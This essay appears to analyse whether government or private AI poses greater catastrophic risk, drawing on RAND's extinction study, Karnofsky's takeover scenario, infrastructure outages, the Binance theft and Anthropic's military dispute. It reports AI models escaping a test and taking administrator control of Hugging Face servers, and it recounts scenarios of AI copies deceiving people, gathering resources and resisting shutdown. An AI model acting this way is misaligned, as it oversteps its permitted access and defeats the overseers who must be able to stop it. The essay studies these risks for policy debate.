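The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team did not consider whether an AI would try to do so. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

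Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Researchers were more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. But the researchers judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would.

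The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems behind the threat, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

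Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

The requirement for physical control is the best support for premise 2. None of the break-ins in July and August gave a model control of a weapon or a chemical plant. According to The Sociable's summary of the study, an AI could get such control without breaking in if a government deliberately brought it into nuclear decisions. That access would be granted, which is the danger identified in the four-premise argument.

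Still, extinction is a much higher threshold than serious harm. An epidemic that killed a million people would not count as extinction in RAND's study, but it would refute the strong form of the argument. Vermeer himself calls an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic", though he expects survivors.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied that RAND had set the bar for extinction too high. It argued that an AI in control of the world could take centuries to eliminate the survivors, or get people to kill one another. The Observatory has a fair point about isolated survivors, but it assumes the AI is already in control and says little about how the AI would gain that control.

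A rogue AI might eventually extend its access through robots. Another RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It adds that the robots' makers could reduce the risk by properly applying existing good practice for securing such machines.

### Whether capability turns into access

In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to explain how an AI could use computer skills to gain control. He assumed that AI systems no cleverer than humans would attack people together, and he set aside the question of why they would. By his estimate, the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more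 than 100 to 1.

Copies of a rogue AI could earn money and use it to rent more machines. They could win human allies through promises, deception or threats, and these allies could rent servers and buy property for them in their own names. The copies could also appear to be working normally for a company while using its servers for something else. Karnofsky calls the result an "AI headquarters", a place where the systems could develop weapons and that governments would find hard to identify or attack.

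In Karnofsky's main scenario, people give the AIs most of their access. Companies run copies of the AIs because it is profitable, and by the time of any attack the systems may already operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The claim that the AIs would find some way to protect themselves from shutdown is the weakest part of the essay. Karnofsky thinks this is likely and gives examples, but he calls the details "necessarily speculative".

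Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a system with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to seek more control over its surroundings, because control helps with most goals. He names persuasion, deception and hacking as ways to get it. He puts the burden of proof on people who say there is nothing to worry about, because nobody has a method that guarantees control over a system smarter than its makers. This is a good argument for caution, but it leaves open how likely such a system is to succeed in gaining control.

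Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They want to block that step with ordinary defences outside the model, such as email filters and browser warnings against phishing, and screening of purchases to prevent biological weapons. They also argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

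The incidents of 2026 partly fit this account. OpenAI's models went to extreme lengths to solve a test, much like the robot, and the company deactivated one of them. But the models failed their test on other companies' servers. The argument about earning trust explains why an organisation might not grant an unreliable system access, but it doesn't apply to a system that takes access without permission. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the defences.

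The two sides therefore disagree mainly about speed. Defenders can prevent the harm if they notice the AI and shut it out before it reaches something dangerous.

In 2026 the defenders were usually quick to act once they had noticed. The AI Security Institute needed about an hour. Noticing took much longer:

- The OpenAI agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its models were behind the breach, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.
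- A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the test could continue.
- Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found it in late July. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.
- The AI Security Institute noticed its own incident three days after the test began.

AI can shorten these delays. Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion with the help of language models, then used them to review more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI often helps defenders more than attackers. The incident also supports their warning against restricting models too tightly. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker,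 so the company had to run GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

Finding flaws is also faster than repairing them. When Anthropic described the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had found, more than 99% were still unpatched. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to absorb a new technology because people have to change how they work. If so, hospitals, water companies and small firms may be slow to adopt AI defences, while an attacking agent does not have to wait for a budget or retrain staff.

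Controlling a company's machinery is much harder than getting access to its files, because many industrial systems sit on separate networks and people can operate some of them by hand. AI agents attacking ordinary company computers have already been faster than the defenders. It is still unclear whether they would also be faster when attacking the physical systems that RAND considers essential.

### State-built cyber agents

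A state-built agent could gain access in the same ways as a private one. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider agents that a military designs to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Their account does not require an AI smarter than people. They find most accounts of a rogue AI too vague about how it would do large-scale damage, and Chin (2025) makes the same criticism in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

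A rogue drone or tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare one going rogue to an industrial accident. A software agent has no such limit, because it can copy itself and keep attacking. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, since threatening to cut them off is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. Smaller countries might also want a "cyber dead hand", similar to the Soviet Perimeter system but cheaper, that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet.

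The private models that escaped in 2026 were looking for test answers, whereas an escaped military agent could already have the aim of shutting down a power grid and the tools to do it. This supports the claim that the worst case is worse for state AI. However, the danger here comes from access the agent acquires, while the four-premise argument attributes it to access that states grant.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought existing tools could already handle most stages of an attack but lacked reliable planning from start to finish. The Hugging Face intrusion, which an agent system carried out from beginning to end, suggests much of this gap has closed.

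A criminal group could also reuse a leaked or stolen military agent, so the distinction between state and private agents could disappear. Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep military agents away from such groups, develop AI that can fight rogue agents, and maintain non-digital backups for essential services. The backups would also help against an escaped private agent.

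## Private AI inside infrastructure, markets and government

The models that broke into Hugging Face had to find their own way out of a test, but most private AI gets its access from customers. A company that wants an AI agent to answer its email gives the agent an email account, and one that wants help with its software gives the agent the code and often permission to change it. Premise 2, that a private AI has little reach and can gain little more, has to hold for this granted access as well as for break-ins.

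OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, more than the population of any country except India and China. Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures measure reach more than control, because most users ask a question and decide for themselves what to do with the answer.

The use of agents, which act for their users, is a better guide to how much control AI has. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with them. Respondents to such surveys are not a random sample, but the figures are probably too low now because of their age.

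Some private AI already controls heavy machinery. In 2018 Google said an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, and that engineers could take over. Google owned both the AI and the machinery, so it didn't need anyone else's permission.

### Many customers, one supplier

A defender of premise 2 could reply that each of these connections is small, and that a shop's agent, for example, can ruin the shop but not much else.

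That reply works if the customers' systems fail independently. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance in any year that their AI fails badly. On average, ten of them will have a failure each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 companies have one in the same year is 1 in 10^2000. If they all use the same model, and a flaw in that model is the only thing that can go wrong, that chance is 1%. The average is still ten failures a year, but now all 1,000 companies fail in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99. The damage in that one year would probably be more than 1,000 times that of a single failure, because a hospital whose systems are down can normally send patients to another hospital, but not if the other hospitals' systems are down too.

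Real customers fall between these extremes. They set up the same model in different ways, and a flaw in a rarely used feature affects only some of them. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same input, and an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the others. A supplier can also send a bad update to all its customers at once. Suppliers depend on other companies too. In October 2025, a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for part of Amazon's cloud disrupted thousands of services, including some AI services.

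Buying from a different company helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, much more often than would happen by chance.

### Who owns the infrastructure

The damage a private AI could do through access it has been given depends partly on who owns a country's critical infrastructure. American officials often say that private companies own 85% of it in the United States. If that were right, private owners could connect AI to most of the country's critical infrastructure, and premise 2 would look very weak.

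Nobody seems to have measured the figure, however. *Is It Really 85 Percent?* (Rosenzweig, 2021) traced the citations back. A 2011 report from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) cited a 2009 report from the Government Accountability Office, which cited the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department.

The earliest known source for the 85 percent figure is the White House's 2002 *National Strategy for Homeland Security*, which calls the private sector the "owner of 85 percent of our infrastructure" and gives no citation. It does not use the word "critical" in that sentence, but by the following year the Heritage Foundation's *Securing America's Critical Infrastructures* had private industry owning and operating about 85% of "critical infrastructures and key assets", also without a source. The figure does not appear in two thorough government reviews from 1997 and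 2001, which would have included the data if it existed. Rosenzweig thinks the figure began as an honest guess.

Three students at George Washington University later looked at who actually owns the infrastructure in water, non-nuclear energy, and food and agriculture. In their Florida example, reported in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (Rosenzweig, 2022), private companies own 77% of the state's water utilities, but the public ones serve 92% of the population. The share of the population served is the better measure of reach, because a flaw in a utility's software affects the people it supplies.

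Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial control systems, went through the students' figures for other states. Public utilities serve 95% of people in Texas, 82% in California and only 38% in Delaware. By his rough count, they serve more than 85% of Americans, so in water the famous percentage roughly matches the public share rather than the private one.

In the energy sector, by contrast, private ownership exceeds 80%, according to the US cybersecurity agency's description in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. When criminals attacked the private company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives no percentage for the whole country and says only that "much" of this infrastructure is in private hands. A private AI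 that ran a large pipeline or an electricity network could affect millions of people without breaking into any system, so premise 2 fails as a general rule.

Private owners may also protect their systems better than public owners do. Peterson says water utilities generally lag far behind the big private electricity, oil and gas companies in control-system security. Many water utilities are small, though, so a lack of money may explain the gap just as well as public ownership does.

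### The flash crash of 2010

Private software has had direct access to financial markets for decades. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. With almost no other buyers left, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

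The fall spread to ordinary shares. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, and roughly $1 trillion in market value had been lost. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most had returned to sensible levels within about 20 minutes, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

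Two US regulators gave this account in September 2010. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that day, and economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

None of these programs had much reach by itself. The fund manager's program could only sell its owner's contracts, and each high-frequency firm traded for its own account. The trillion-dollar fall came from their reactions to one another, so adding up what each private system is allowed to do can badly understate what they can do together.

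The crash is weaker evidence about AI, because the selling program followed one fixed rule and did not learn. A more capable system might have detected the collapse and stopped, but if many firms had used the same system, they might all have tried to sell at once.

The harm was also brief, and a private exchange's safeguard helped end it. A similar accident in 2012 mostly hurt the firm responsible. Faulty trading software lost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the company needed a rescue within days. Its failure fits Premise 2 quite well.

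### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of a computer's operating system, where it can monitor everything else. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a routine update to the rules for detecting attacks. One rule required a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. Many machines restarted, loaded the same update and crashed again.

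CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them crashed before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states lost service. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

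The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest evidence of how much depends on private software. Hospitals and airlines each bought the company's product for good reasons, without any government ordering them to, and together they gave one company the ability to stop all of their work at once. The outage affected less than 1% of computers, but it caused widespread disruption because those computers belonged to organisations that other people rely on.

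The CrowdStrike crash was caused by an ordinary programming mistake and involved no rogue AI. A learned model would rarely fail in exactly the same way on millions of machines in the same hour. But a rogue agent with the same access could do far worse than crash machines. It could copy files, change records or wait to act. How likely that is depends on whether customers would trust an agent with such access. CrowdStrike's customers trusted its software because it had worked well for years.

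### The Binance theft of 2026

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times the amount stolen from Bybit in 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea for both thefts. The EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarises the company's account. Over several months, the attackers used a tampered download for software developers and a fake recruitment process to get inside the company. Binance's internal AI tools then helped them reach the devices of the engineers who looked after its cryptocurrency wallets.

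Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), at an average of about $26 million a minute. According to the same article, $2.85 billion has since been blocked, which leaves about $3.5 billion unblocked.

AI was less important to the Binance hack than Landymore (2026) suggests in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. Landymore blames employees who were "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what software to write and accepting much of what it produces. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the attack was new because the victim had an AI for the attackers to use. He says the other steps needed no AI.

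Giving an AI access therefore carries a risk that doesn't depend on the AI's own aims. Whoever takes over an agent gets all the access its owner gave it, and an assistant that can look things up and act across a whole company is more useful to a thief than one employee's password. But the Binance tool was hijacked, so the theft isn't evidence of what an AI would do otherwise. The attackers also apparently worked for a state, so the case doesn't clearly support either side of the comparison between private and government AI.

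Most of the loss fell on the company. Binance says it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. It has also rebuilt the systems involved and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). A smaller exchange might have collapsed and lost its customers' money.

### Commercial models in the military

Governments also buy private AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models to about 3 million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. It also raised the limit on its contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines surveillance data and picks out possible targets,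 to about $1.3 billion.

The department had begun using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with the models, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

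The dispute over those two prohibitions began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

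The department did not want a supplier to have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the department's case more fully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a military cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The worry is reasonable because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work.

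Hegseth made two conflicting threats in case Anthropic refused. He would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage the military. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the country could not do without it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. At about the same time, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*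 (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department of War's exclusion of Claude from its systems under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court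 to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, which existed only in a contract. This is the most useful fact in the case for the four-premise argument. Once a company hands over a model on those terms, the state decides what to connect it to, and the company has little influence apart from how it trained the model and whether it keeps supplying new ones.

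### Which safety standards apply

Some critics think militaries should not use these models for such work at all. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that commercial models are entering defence systems without the proof of safety that engineers would demand of other dangerous equipment.

Safety engineers normally ask first how much harm society will accept, then have to show that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and West follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below it. The US military has its own standard for identifying hazards and deciding which risks are acceptable. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for a language model that helps choose targets.

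Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have filled this gap by borrowing terms from safety engineering and weakening their meaning. In engineering, a *safety case* is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so developers have nothing definite to test it against. Khlaaf and West also reject the common defence that a model only needs to do as well as the average person. Models fail less predictably than people and in different ways, so even if a model does about as well on average, its worst failures can be much worse.

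Their point about general-purpose models seems right, and it applies especially to a permission as broad as "all lawful uses", because a model can perform badly at a use that is legal.

They are less convincing when they mainly blame the developers. In the Claude dispute, the developer called the model too unreliable for a task and the government wanted the restriction removed. Starr's principle does not favour Anthropic either. He thought a technical expert in a democracy should measure the risk and let elected bodies decide how much to accept, whereas Anthropic wanted its own judgment written into the contract. Starr had publicly agreed limits in mind, which neither a supplier's terms of use nor a general permission provides.

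In an earlier paper with Meredith Whittaker, published in 2024, Khlaaf and West warned that military models built on commercial ones may also inherit their weaknesses. Developers train commercial models largely on public web pages, where an enemy can plant misleading text. The resulting flaws may affect both the military model and every business that uses the same commercial model.

### Builders and operators

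Few of the systems that make the argument alarming are government-built. Anthropic built Claude and a start-up built the FAA's congestion tool, though the state runs both. Claude Gov is hard to classify even by the definition used here, because Anthropic built it for national security customers from its commercial technology. If a government nationalised an AI laboratory, the laboratory's models would then count as government-built but would still be connected to the same things.

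The danger comes from states using these systems at scale, so the argument's conclusion should be that government-operated AI poses a different order of risk from privately operated AI.

A defender can accept this correction and argue that the main point still holds. No company commands a nuclear arsenal. Michigan's unemployment agency could take wages from people it had wrongly accused of fraud, whereas Binance cannot take money from people who never opened an account. On this view, the asymmetry remains, and it was always about who operates the AI.

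This reply largely succeeds for the worst case, since a private operator would have to gain access, or deceive a government, to do harm on the scale of a nuclear war. But the restated argument is narrower than the original seemed. It is no reason to worry less about how private companies build AI, because a flaw that starts in a private laboratory can end up in a missile-warning centre.

It is also not always clear who operates a system. The hospitals ran the computers that failed in July 2024, but CrowdStrike could change what those computers did without asking the hospitals. When a customer uses a model on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can alter or withdraw it at any time. Claude Gov was closer to a simple sale, because Anthropic could not intervene once the department had it. The supplier's control varies by degree between these arrangements, and a contract may divide control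 in ways that neither side notices until there is a failure.

Private operators can affect as many people as a government does, so the asymmetry does not rest on size alone. CrowdStrike's mistake, for example, affected more countries than Robodebt did. The remaining difference is that states mostly keep certain powers for themselves, such as using military force and compelling people to pay. Where the state also owns the power stations and pipelines, as Rosenzweig says it does in China, the gap between government and private operators is wider than it is in the United States.

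## Whether companies or governments are better held in check

States can use force and tax people without their consent. According to Premise 4, they also lack the checks that keep private failures small. Bylund and Bate argued this about companies and states in general. Tabarrok, who writes about economics, applied the argument to AI in 2024, and several people who work on AI risk responded to him.

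### Tabarrok's argument

Tabarrok argues that most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would occur outside any one country and after its current leaders had left office, so most of the victims could not vote against them. He therefore expects governments to ignore the danger, as he thinks they ignore the harm that public debt and climate change will do to later generations.

Governments have a strong incentive to be better armed than their rivals. Tabarrok expects them to put AI into weapons whatever rules they set for companies, and he points to autonomous drones in Ukraine and US military contracts with Palantir and Anduril. Within their own countries, he expects governments to use AI for predictive policing and propaganda, and to make rules that protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

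If he is right, state control would slow the useful applications of AI more than the dangerous ones. His precedent is nuclear technology. Governments raced one another to build the most destructive weapons in history while tightly restricting civilian use, and the nuclear power industry stagnated.

Tabarrok doubts that campaigners can avoid this by asking for better rules. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it. He says oil and gas have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so the law now obstructs clean energy. In a later reply to critics, he added that anyone who spreads fear of AI, even in support of one sensible rule, also helps people who want senseless ones.

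### What his critics said

The most damaging reply, made by one commenter on Tabarrok's essay, is that regulating companies and building military AI are separate choices. A state can leave companies alone and spend heavily on military AI, or restrict companies and spend little. Another commenter asked how the absence of regulation would keep governments from working on AI, and suggested that only a law could do that.

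Nuclear history fits this reply better than it fits Tabarrok's argument. The United States used the atomic bomb in 1945, nine years before Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, so strict rules on civilian power cannot have caused the weapons programme.

Armed forces now buy commercial models, so a rule that slows commercial development should slow the military too. But Tabarrok's claim is about relative speed, and it could still hold if officials kept the public from using a model they still used themselves.

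Another critic found it odd to distrust governments for thinking only as far as the next election and then rely on firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered with the example of a retiring farmer, who won't need the soil after the last harvest but still won't exhaust it, because that would lower the farm's sale price. An official at the end of a term has no asset to sell and so lacks this incentive to protect future value.

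The example works for damage to the farmer's own land. If the farmer's pesticide poisons a neighbour's well, the farm sells for the same price unless the buyer expects to have to pay for the damage. An AI company's share price likewise reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that someone can make the company pay for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but think having none would be worse. He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He wants narrow rules, such as a duty to tell the public what a company's internal systems can do, which would make a secret project impossible. Such a rule gives officials little power to misuse, so much of Tabarrok's objection doesn't apply to it. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, worried that the much stronger rules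 some people want could lead to totalitarianism, or hand safety work to governments that are worse at it than companies. Their disagreement depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is without regulation, which nobody knows how to measure.

Tabarrok's prediction that governments will race is plausible but incomplete. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that China requires a security assessment before any public release of a generative model, and that more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Censorship is part of the purpose, so the filings are weak evidence of military caution, but they do count against the claim that no country can regulate because its rival won't. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that rivalry between states is a reason for stronger rules, because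 a race without them endangers everyone in it.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Free-market writers usually put liability first among the checks on companies. Victims can sue for damages, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. This works only if victims can find out who caused the harm and prove it, and the company has enough money to pay.

Companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that would cost more than they are worth. If an accident has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, society's expected loss is *pH*. A company worth *W* can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is *p* × min(*H*, *W*). Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion and the company's is $100 million. Spending $1 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost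 the company ten times what it could expect to save.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, shows on a small scale how little money may be left for people with claims against an AI company. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is about 3% of the old valuation, and in an American bankruptcy people with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the lawyers running the case. The service will keep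 running under its new owner. The lawsuits may have had little to do with the bankruptcy, but the effect on people with unpaid claims is the same whatever caused it.

When a private company causes enough harm, the public ends up paying for it. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 left Tepco, the plant's private owner, with compensation and clean-up costs far greater than it could pay, and the Japanese government took control of the company the following year.

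Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that limited liability subsidises risk, a conclusion libertarians may find uncomfortable. He reasoned that a developer who keeps the profit from a gamble while strangers bear the loss is taking something from them without consent, and that a free market depends on preventing this just as it depends on preventing theft.

Ordinary liability insurance would not help with a risk of killing everyone, because nobody would survive to make a claim and an insurer would therefore sell the policy for very little. Soares instead proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would make advance payments to everyone they put at risk, in exchange for being allowed to take that risk.

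US agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death for 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, and a 1% risk would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Poorer countries use lower values, which would reduce that total, but it would still be far more than any company could pay.

Pricing is the scheme's weak point because experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of ten, and premiums would differ just as much. Soares doubted that the world could run such a scheme. He supported an international shutdown enforced by states as a last resort, though he expected government intervention to fail. His argument gives a consistent libertarian a reason to restrain private developers, so distrust of the state is not by itself an argument for leaving them alone. The argument does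 not show that states can be trusted.

### Suing a government

A government can raise the money to pay damages, but often nobody can force it to pay because, under *sovereign immunity*, a person can sue a state only if the state consents. Defenders of the rule usually argue that taxpayers would bear the cost and that judges should not remake policy through damages claims.

In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the United States consented to many suits over its employees' carelessness. The Act's exceptions include claims over a *discretionary function* (roughly, a decision that involves a policy judgment), the combat activities of the armed forces in time of war, and injuries that happen abroad.

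Two air disasters show how much the exceptions matter. After the 2025 collision near Washington, victims' families sued, and the government admitted that December that mistakes by its controller and the army crew had contributed. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it was descending toward them. Families sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, and in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the claims against both. In 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran without admitting legal liability.

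Immunity can thus extend to a private builder. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor can escape liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about. How courts would apply this test to a language model is uncertain, because nobody can specify precisely what the model will do.

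A faulty AI in missile warning would probably fall within the exceptions, but a faulty benefits system might not. Immunity also protects a government more from paying damages than from court orders to stop what it is doing, such as the one issued when a court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic. Premise 4 therefore overstates the problem for administrative systems but is close to right for military ones.

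### Customers, voters and secrets

Customers can leave a company that causes harm, but this check works only if they know about the harm, and it works better if they are the ones harmed. Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's models by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Competition can also make a company less careful, since a rival may release first. Leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to argue that they could not slow down because China would not. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, in June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed compulsory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models. A sceptic might say that he wanted to burden smaller rivals, but if he was sincere, the head of a leading laboratory does not think the market is a sufficient check.

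Citizens can vote a government out, though they judge it on many things at once and foreigners get no vote. Australians replaced the government that ran Robodebt in 2022, and its successor set up the royal commission. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Elections vary more between countries as a check than markets do, so "the state" in premise 4 covers institutions with very different records.

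Governments also reverse some mistakes that lose them no votes. In the 1990s, US officials treated encryption software as a munition, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

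All these checks depend on information. A company can withhold it as a trade secret, and what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes largely from the companies' own disclosures. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants compulsory reporting, with power to investigate. A government can go further by making disclosure a crime.

Many AI laws also exempt national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it also covers a private company's targeting software if the company sells it only to armies. If police later use the same software for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. But the Act does cover civil administration. It classes software that decides who may receive public benefits as high-risk,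 which brings duties that do not apply to a film-recommendation system.

### How unregulated private AI is in late 2026

The largest developers now work under considerable government control, but in the United States much of that control has an uncertain legal basis. President Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory regime without a statute.

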